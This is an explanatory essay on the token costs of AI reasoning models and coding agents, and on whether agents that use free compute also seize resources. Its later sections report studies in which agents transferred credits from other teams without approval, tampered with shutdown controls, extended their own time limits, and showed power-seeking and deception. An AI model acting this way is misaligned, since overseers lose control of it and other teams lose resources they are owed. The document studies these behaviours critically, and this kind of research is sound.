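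## Evidence from deployment: who pays for the extra tokens

At $10 per million tokens, the 901-token answer to 2 plus 3 costs less than a cent. Coding agents use far more tokens because they read files, run programs and edit code over many rounds. By 2026, some companies were spending thousands of dollars per employee each month on AI.

### Where a coding agent's tokens go

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model tried four times to fix each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code.

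Most of these were tokens the agent read rather than wrote. The agent software sends the model the whole history of the task again in every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 rounds the history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 2.45 million. After 100 rounds it has read 9.9 million, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the reading. (Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but with steady additions it is quadratic.)

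Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed and stored in a cache. At the GPT-5 prices in the study, a million tokens cost $1.25 to read for the first time, $0.125 to reread from the cache and $10 to write. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file in round 10 of 50, the first reading costs about $0.006 at these prices and the 40 rereadings cost a total of $0.025. Even with the discount, rereading was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill at every stage of the work.

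If an unnecessary check takes an extra round, the model has to generate the tokens in the check and also reread everything that came before. A length penalty that covers only reasoning tokens would miss most of this expense.

### Paying more for the same result

Token use varied widely even when the same model worked on the same problem. The highest token count among the four runs was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times the lowest.

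Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs by cost and compared their success rates. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they repeated the analysis with output tokens alone, success fell at the higher levels. The expensive runs also contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

An early mistake could explain both a run's length and its failure, as in Su and colleagues' comparison of short and long attempts, so we can't tell how many successes a customer would lose by stopping expensive runs early. But on average, a run that costs twice as much isn't noticeably more likely to succeed.

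Differences between models are easier to interpret. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and a gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved. On those problems, about half of the file views and edits by some of the more expensive models were repeats. A customer who chose one of these models paid for extra work, since another model solved the same problems with fewer tokens.

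GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The free-resource view predicts that models will keep working while a problem remains unsolved, but it doesn't explain why some persist so much more than others. Bai and colleagues think models lack a reliable way to recognize that they should give up.

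Customers also can't easily predict the bill. Experts estimated how long each problem would take a human developer, but 11.1% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

The models' own forecasts weren't much better. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and estimate its token use without fixing anything. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to guess too low, as the models in BAGEN did partway through their tasks. The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the guesses, but removing it made the underestimates worse. Forecasting can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than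 6% as much.

### The bills at Uber and elsewhere

Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April 2026 that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. News Ghana's *Uber Caps Staff AI Spending After Budget Overrun* says this took four months, while *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) says the money ran out in the first quarter.

Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, though employees can ask permission to spend more, according to *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026). Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rise in AI use to more useful features for customers.

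Mint reported in mid-2026 that AI spending had risen 13-fold in a year among customers of Ramp, the spend-management company that ran the budget-counter tests. The 1% of customers that spent the most per employee paid about $7,450 per employee each month, compared with $11 for the median customer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* estimates that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

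These figures are approximate. Inc. Russia notes that many of Ramp's customers are technology companies, so its data may overstate how widely American businesses use AI. Ramp also warns that its estimates for the top 1% are volatile, and it has revised them upwards. But the data leave little doubt that customers pay real money, and that a small group of companies pays most of it.

Company bills are much weaker evidence of why models use so many tokens. Many employers encouraged heavy use, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta had a leaderboard that gave top users titles such as "Token Legend", and Uber reportedly ranked its staff too. An engineer who runs five unnecessary agents to climb a leaderboard can produce the same bill as one who runs one inefficient agent. Mint reports that Meta and Amazon have since scrapped their leaderboards.

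### What people chose and what agents chose

Uday Kiran Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, proposed a formula that helps separate the two causes. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* gives it as:

Total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

The first two terms measure how widely people use the tools. Medisetty describes the next three as "the work the agent does on its own behalf". If requests per turn and tokens per request both rise by 20%, total spending rises by 44%, even if employees ask for nothing more.

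In practice, people also influence those three terms. A session can get longer because the user keeps asking for changes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes Branden Jenkins, a software executive who spent $1,000 on tokens in one weekend. His account automatically added another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Jenkins blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes, but also on his own habit of encouraging it to continue in directions he later rejected. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that specifying a task carefully can also substantially change how many tokens an agent uses on it.

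Uber's later savings show how much spending depends on the system around the model. By August, its weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, yet total spending had been stable since April. Uber reports that, with the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak and the cost per session by 52%.

Some of Uber's changes limited the agents directly, for example by capping interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens. Another kept stored text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle. At the GPT-5 prices above, rereading a 400,000-token history costs $0.05 from the cache but $0.50 after the cache expires. Under the five-minute limit, a ten-minute break could therefore make the next request much more expensive without the model doing any extra thinking.

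Ramp's economists also looked for signs of agents working without people. If agents ran around the clock, token use would be fairly even over the week, with about 14% on Sundays. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that the Sunday share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% share for ordinary card transactions.

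The economists conclude that employees start and supervise most AI work. This makes it unlikely that unattended agents account for most of the bills, but an agent started by an employee can still use ten times as many tokens as the task requires.

### Spending slows while token use grows

Token spending by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July 2026, then only 1.5% over August and September combined, even as the number of tokens kept rising. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that AI spending rose 1.65% in October while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If those figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens rose by about 29%.

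Lower prices have not always held spending down. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens would cost 2.75 times as much.

Ramp attributes the 2026 slowdown mainly to falling prices and more efficient models. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* adds that OpenAI halved its prices for two GPT-6 models in September and that Anthropic also made large cuts. Customers also set budget limits and sent some requests to cheaper models. The slowdown may be temporary, since spending rose 8.9% between September 23 and October 23.

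An average price can also fall without any provider changing its prices, because the mix of tokens changes, for example when agents reread more cached text. The rise in token use is therefore not evidence that models are overthinking more, and we can't infer the cost of a finished task from the fall in the average price.

Real price cuts narrow the specification gap. In the earlier example, 10,000 extra tokens cost a user $0.10 and improved accuracy by an amount worth $0.02 to her. At $2 per million tokens instead of $10, they would cost $0.02 and she would break even, although she would still have to wait for the answer.

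### Who gains from longer thinking

A provider that charges by the token can earn more when its models think longer. Freedom Bunker reports that this kind of metered use brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%.

Artola Velasco and colleagues analyse the incentive as a game in which competing providers each choose how much compute to use on a task. More compute improves the answer but raises the price and the provider's profit per answer. Users prefer the provider that offers the largest difference between the value of the answer and its price. The benefit to society is the value of the answer minus the cost of producing it, because the price only moves money from the user to the provider.

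In their example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user, and providers charge 25% more than their costs. One provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. Its only rival is so expensive that the user gains at most $0.375 by choosing it. The table shows the first provider's options and the result of an auction that Artola Velasco and colleagues propose as a remedy.

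| Arrangement | Value of answer | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low compute | $1.40 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| High compute | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Low compute, auction | $1.40 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.65 | $1.15 |

The provider chooses high compute because this quadruples its profit and the user still has no better offer. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove more generally that when users always pick the best offer, the leading provider raises its compute to the highest level at which it still beats any offer a rival could make. Stronger competition therefore limits the waste. If the rival could offer a gain of $0.60, the first provider would have to return to low compute to keep its customer.

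In the auction, providers bid a price and a level of quality, and a platform chooses the best combination for the user. The winner receives the value of its answer minus the gain that the second-best bidder offered. Its own bid doesn't affect this payment, so it does best by choosing the compute level with the greatest total gain. But the user isn't necessarily better off. In the example, the provider keeps the savings, and the user gains $0.50 under the auction, slightly less than the $0.55 she gets when the provider wastes compute.

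Simulated markets gave mixed support for the theory. Artola Velasco and colleagues measured how well several models answered GSM8K problems, then calculated what profit-seeking providers would do. When providers used nine non-reasoning models and could generate up to 64 answers and select the best, competition reduced the total gain to 16% below the possible maximum. The loss was only about 0.6% with three small reasoning models.

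The loss may have been small partly because the reasoning was very cheap. The average price was $0.00018 for an answer worth about $0.007 to the user, so even a large percentage increase in tokens would have wasted little money. The researchers also couldn't control the reasoning models' effort directly, so they generated 32 answers to each question, sorted them by length and treated five length groups as effort levels. Expensive agents could give providers more opportunity to waste a customer's money, but the simulations didn't include them.

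The theory also assumes that providers profit from every extra token. Mint reports that AI companies were still subsidizing their services in 2026. A provider that sells tokens below cost loses money when a model thinks longer, though it may accept the loss to attract customers.

Flat subscriptions give providers a similar incentive to economize. If a customer pays $100 a month and each task costs the provider $2, the provider starts losing money after 50 tasks. If the model uses twice as many tokens per task, the provider starts losing money after 25. A provider with too few chips has a further reason to shorten its models' thinking, because generating tokens for one customer leaves less capacity for others.

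### How providers have tried to reduce token use

Providers offer effort settings and models that decide how much to think, and they have also changed their defaults. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium. It said some users were waiting so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen.

Users complained that the tool had gotten worse. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, according to gu-log (2026), and later called it a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would also test high effort as the default for business customers, despite the extra tokens and delay.

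This suggests that some users want more thinking than a lower-effort setting provides, and that long reasoning isn't always against their wishes. But two other problems affected the tool in the same period, a bug that discarded the model's earlier thinking and an instruction to write less, so the complaints can't all be about effort. Subscribers also pay a flat fee. Until they reach their usage limit, extra thinking makes them wait longer but doesn't cost them more, and they might choose differently if they paid for each token.

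Defaults can also raise costs. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Chris Talevi of the software company Domino Data Lab says that providers tend to make their best model the default, and that many people use expensive models to write emails. A provider may choose this default to increase revenue or because it expects users to prefer better answers, and the choice alone isn't enough to tell which.

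Another approach is to charge for results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges for its support agent only when the agent resolves a query. The seller then pays for wasted tokens and failed attempts, which resembles the economic remedy of making the party that carries out a project bear its full costs. If the seller charges $1 per resolved query and resolves 80% of all queries, it loses money once its average cost exceeds $0.80 per query, so it has a strong incentive to prevent unnecessary work.

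Charging for results is risky when costs are unpredictable. Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, says in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) that agents' inability to predict their own costs is the main obstacle to this kind of pricing. A seller that handles many similar queries can still base its price on past averages, but one that accepts unfamiliar coding tasks might lose the profit from many successful jobs on a single job that runs far longer than expected.

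## Evidence on whether the habit extends to taking resources

Uber and other companies paid for tokens that they had allowed their agents to use. A more serious worry is that an agent trained with free compute might also obtain compute, money or access that nobody gave it.

An agent can use everything it is allowed, ask for more, or take more without permission, and doing one of these doesn't mean it will do the others. It might use its whole token budget and then stop, or it might move credits out of another team's account when it has barely touched its own budget. Ramp's coding agents ignored their budget counter, but they also never used the tool that let them request a larger budget.

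### The argument from instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means. With more hardware, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them, and one that wants to cure a disease can run more simulations. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the means Bostrom had in mind: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological advancement and resource acquisition.

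*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises the idea by measuring an agent's power as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and each goal assigns every room a random value between 0 and 1. The single room is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three is worth 0.75 on average. The best of the four rooms is behind the second door 75% of the time, so most goals favour that door. Extra compute is like extra rooms, because an agent can ignore any surplus and still do everything it could do before.

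However, Turner and colleagues prove that an action can tend to give an agent more power without tending to be optimal. One reason to expect this is that large gains under a few goals can raise an option's average value. An option worth 10 under 30% of goals and nothing under the rest has an average value of 3. An option always worth 1 has a lower average but is the better choice under 70% of goals.

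### What the critics dispute

Gallow argues that agents will not necessarily pursue resources just because those resources would be valuable to have. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

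Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving each possible outcome a random number, independent of the others, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either act, even when one of them is to acquire resources. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later, but none of these is a general bias towards acquiring resources.

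The bias towards later choices resembles the doors example. But Gallow also lets agents care about how they reach an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize more hardware, even if the hardware would let it calculate more digits. Gallow points out that many formal treatments, including Turner and colleagues', make an assumption that excludes such preferences.

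Other critics question different parts of the argument. Sharadin says in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their objection doesn't apply to resource acquisition.

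Gallow's result doesn't transfer directly to reasoning models, because an outcome reward is far from random. Gallow grants the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, and acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. A model that has learned to aim at correct answers would often get more of them on hard problems if it had more compute. The dispute is then about what the model would have to give up to get that compute.

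### What budget-filling can tell us about taking

An agent takes compute for the sake of its goal only if it chooses actions by their effect on that goal, more compute would help, it notices a way to get more, and the benefit outweighs the effort and the risk of a penalty.

If a model keeps trying new approaches to an unsolved problem until its tokens run out, that is some evidence that it acts on the value of more compute, but almost no evidence about the last condition. An outcome reward doesn't penalize tokens used within the limit, whereas crossing the limit might end the run, fail the task or earn a penalty.

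Rechecking 2 plus 3 is even weaker evidence that a model would take resources. If promoting a goal just means raising the chance of achieving it, a thirteenth derivation promotes the goal slightly, but any real risk would outweigh that benefit. The models in Fan and colleagues' exams also mostly ignored the point values, which an agent seeking resources to raise its score would have had good reason to use.

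### Two ways the habit could spread

Models could also use up their budgets of other resources because the same incentive exists whenever the reward doesn't penalize using a resource. In that case, an agent would learn to overuse searches separately from tokens. Alternatively, the model could learn a general disposition from its training on tokens, such as "use whatever is available", and apply it in new settings.

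These explanations predict different results when a developer penalizes only token use. If the incentive is responsible, the model should use fewer tokens but just as many searches, or more if searching can replace thinking. If a general disposition is responsible, training the model to save tokens should also make it more careful with searches, money and time.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) supports the incentive explanation. In one training run, the reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In another, each tool call reduced the reward for a right answer by 0.05, so a right answer earned 0.85 with three calls and 0.65 with seven. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this penalty cut the average number of rounds with tool calls from 6.83 to 2.77 during training and from 5.1 to 1.7 in later tests, where accuracy was comparable.

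But models don't always use a free resource heavily. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that agents that reason about images almost stopped using their tools during standard reinforcement learning, even as their accuracy improved. Adding a bonus for tool use raised the share of attempts with at least one tool call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy rose only modestly. The outcome reward didn't limit tool use in either study, so how much the tools contributed to the answers probably also affected how often the agents used them.

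Agents can also substitute one resource for another. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes some agents that think briefly and call tools often, and others that think longer and make fewer calls, more of which succeed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that penalizing token use could lead an agent to make more tool calls.

Some evidence suggests that learned token habits carry over to new tasks. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that models trained under a fixed token budget also wrote shorter responses on science questions and programming problems outside their training. But a Qwen model trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens scored 9 points lower than the original on both kinds of problem when both models could use 64,000. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) trained models to use fewer tokens on mathematics alone, and one version used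 53% to 58% fewer tokens on other reasoning tasks, with higher average accuracy.

In both results, the resource is tokens both before and after the task changes. Both also involve a habit of saving tokens, and a habit of spending them might carry over less well.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test across resources. The researchers trained small agents with limits on tokens, calls to other programs, or steps, and told each agent its total and remaining budget at every turn. Agents penalized for exceeding their budgets were more likely to succeed within them than agents trained on task success alone. The agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training, and those with step limits carried the skill over to a new benchmark. But each resource had its own separately trained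 agent, so the results don't show whether a model that learns to save tokens also learns to save steps.

A literature search found no experiments that penalize the use of one resource in training and then measure the use of another. Such an experiment could start with two copies of a model and penalize only one of them for using tokens. Researchers would then count each copy's searches on new tasks where searching carries no penalty. They would need tasks where searching can't replace thinking, because otherwise the penalized copy might search more to save tokens, which could hide a general habit of saving. They would also have to account for the number of turns, since an agent that writes less may take fewer turns and so have fewer opportunities to search.

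### Agents that stop with budget left

If models had a general tendency to use every available resource, agents with unfinished work should rarely stop early. Many do.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business tasks in areas such as logistics and finance. Each task had a limit on tool calls, always higher than the number used in a successful reference run. On the largest tasks, 54% of failed final answers came from agents that had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their calls left. On the smallest tasks, failed final answers rarely came from agents that had stopped this early.

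More calls could have helped agents succeed. Liu, Su and colleagues looked at runs on the largest tasks in which a business operation failed within the number of calls that the reference run made. Within that number, 5% of these runs succeeded. The share rose to 27% with the extra calls that the limit allowed. The gain comes from agents that kept going, and those that stopped might have succeeded less often if they had continued too. Even so, an agent that cared only about success would have had good reason to continue.

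*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found a similar pattern in web searches. A standard agent levelled off at 30.7% accuracy with a budget of 30 calls and left additional budget unused. A system designed to track its budget made more calls as the limit rose. Its accuracy climbed from 29.8% with a budget of 3 calls to 37.4% with a budget of 200, so the standard agent was missing answers that more searching could find.

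Models given the same task and rules can differ greatly in how much of their budget they use. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, an agent can end an attempt by declaring that it is done. When that declaration was wrong, Gemini had typically used 19% of its budget and Jev 15%, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol had typically used 94% to 96%.

In one experiment reported in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents ran out of budget in 21 of 60 runs, and some did much better when the researchers removed the limit. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened an input file in one run and received only part of it, with a warning that there was more. It produced 49 answers, marked the task as complete and left nearly 4.95 million tokens of its budget unused.

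Strong agents can also leave money unspent when their users want them to spend it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days and $3,000 in credits each to write a research paper. The agents could check their spending, and the researchers encouraged them to use what remained. One used just over a third of its credits and the other 40%, although neither paper met its agent's own standard for acceptance.

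Both agents submitted reports before the deadline, describing what they would do with more time. That is close to asking for it, but the researchers themselves decided to give the agents another 24 hours. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. The agents seem to have misjudged how much work was still worth doing, which is nearly the opposite of a drive to acquire resources.

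An agent that stops before using its full token budget might still take other resources. It could see no use for more tokens but take a password that would finish the task. To find out whether agents do this, researchers have to give them an opportunity to take something useful.

### When taking would finish the task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven simulated office tasks. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service running when its credits are about to fall short. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent has to start a training job before a deadline, and can either request a larger quota or use a more powerful GPU account that doesn't belong to it. Two other tasks let the agent tamper with controls that would otherwise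 shut down a training run or a virtual machine.

The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran each version 210 times. The table shows how often the agents took the shortcut.

| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
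| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Across all eight versions, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). About 18 of those runs were in versions that permitted it, so they don't count as taking something without permission. Some of the other shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, didn't involve compute or money.

The agents took shortcuts mainly when these were useful, as the argument from incentives predicts. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. But when the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in fewer than 20% of runs, whereas an agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken it every time. In one task where the route was blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred them from another team, saying that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same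 shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed 83 of the cases in which an agent took a shortcut and found that in 74 the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. An agent may therefore ask for a resource before taking it, so its response to a refusal is more informative than the request.

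Training could affect that response. Lamb and colleagues compare two rewards for runs that go over budget, 0 and −1. With a reward of 0, an agent that would fail within its budget loses nothing by overspending, because failure also earns 0. With a reward of −1, it has a reason to stay within the limit even when it can't finish.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. The main results don't include a comparison between these differences and how much the same models overthink, so we can't tell from them whether models that waste tokens are more likely to take credits.

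Developers have also documented agents that extended their own time limits and others that diverted computing power to uses nobody had requested. These cases show that taking resources can happen outside a benchmark, but not how common it is or whether it came from a habit of long reasoning.

### What happened during one model's training

If learning to use free compute also taught models to seek power, power-seeking should become more common during reinforcement learning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies from several stages of training. They gave each copy the same 76 prompts and used GPT-4o to judge whether the responses showed behaviour such as evading shutdown or deceiving people.

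| Stage of training | Responses flagged |
| --- | --- |
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The later fall is larger and more consistent. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter version also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning.

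The classifications depend heavily on which model judges the responses. Alparslan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the smaller model's responses, and the two judges agreed 68.75% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200, at 55.3%, and highest on the final model, at 88.2%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the final responses may be easier to classify.

A simpler explanation, consistent with the numbers, is that Gemini scored nearly every response close to zero throughout. The number of responses GPT-4o flagged and the number the judges disagreed about were both 19 after the imitation stage and both 9 for the final model. The two counts are equal at ten of the 16 stages and differ by at most three at the others. The average gap between the judges' scores is also almost the same as GPT-4o's average score. If Gemini did score this way, agreement would rise automatically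 whenever GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and the whole rise and fall would depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

Long reasoning could have distorted the results as well. The researchers limited responses to a length of 1,024, presumably tokens, but don't discuss whether this cut any of them short. A reasoning model can easily use that many tokens before it starts its answer. If later copies of the model reasoned for longer, the judge might have seen less of what they planned to do and flagged fewer responses for that reason. Counting the unfinished responses at each stage would be a simple check.

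Even with a better judge and no limit, the prompts would test resource acquisition only indirectly. Their six categories are evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Hacking and copying could give a model more compute, but the other four have little to do with acquiring resources. The prompts also ask the model to describe what it would do, while the agents in *Instrumental Choices* had real controls. The results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that outcome rewards steadily increase power-seeking, and they come from a single family of models.

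### Whether permission changes what a model learns

In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, what a model learned from cheating depended on whether the training presented the cheating as permitted. The comparison is only an analogy, since using a token budget isn't cheating, but it suggests that the same long chain of thought could teach a model different things depending on what the developer had asked for.

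When a developer only sets a compute limit, the model is allowed to use all of it, so doing so doesn't teach it to break a rule. But if the training prompts ask for brief reasoning and the reward ignores length, the model can earn full reward while disregarding an instruction about resources. This second kind of training seems more likely to produce an agent that disregards other limits too. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with the same reward but different instructions, then giving each copy the chance to use another team's credits.
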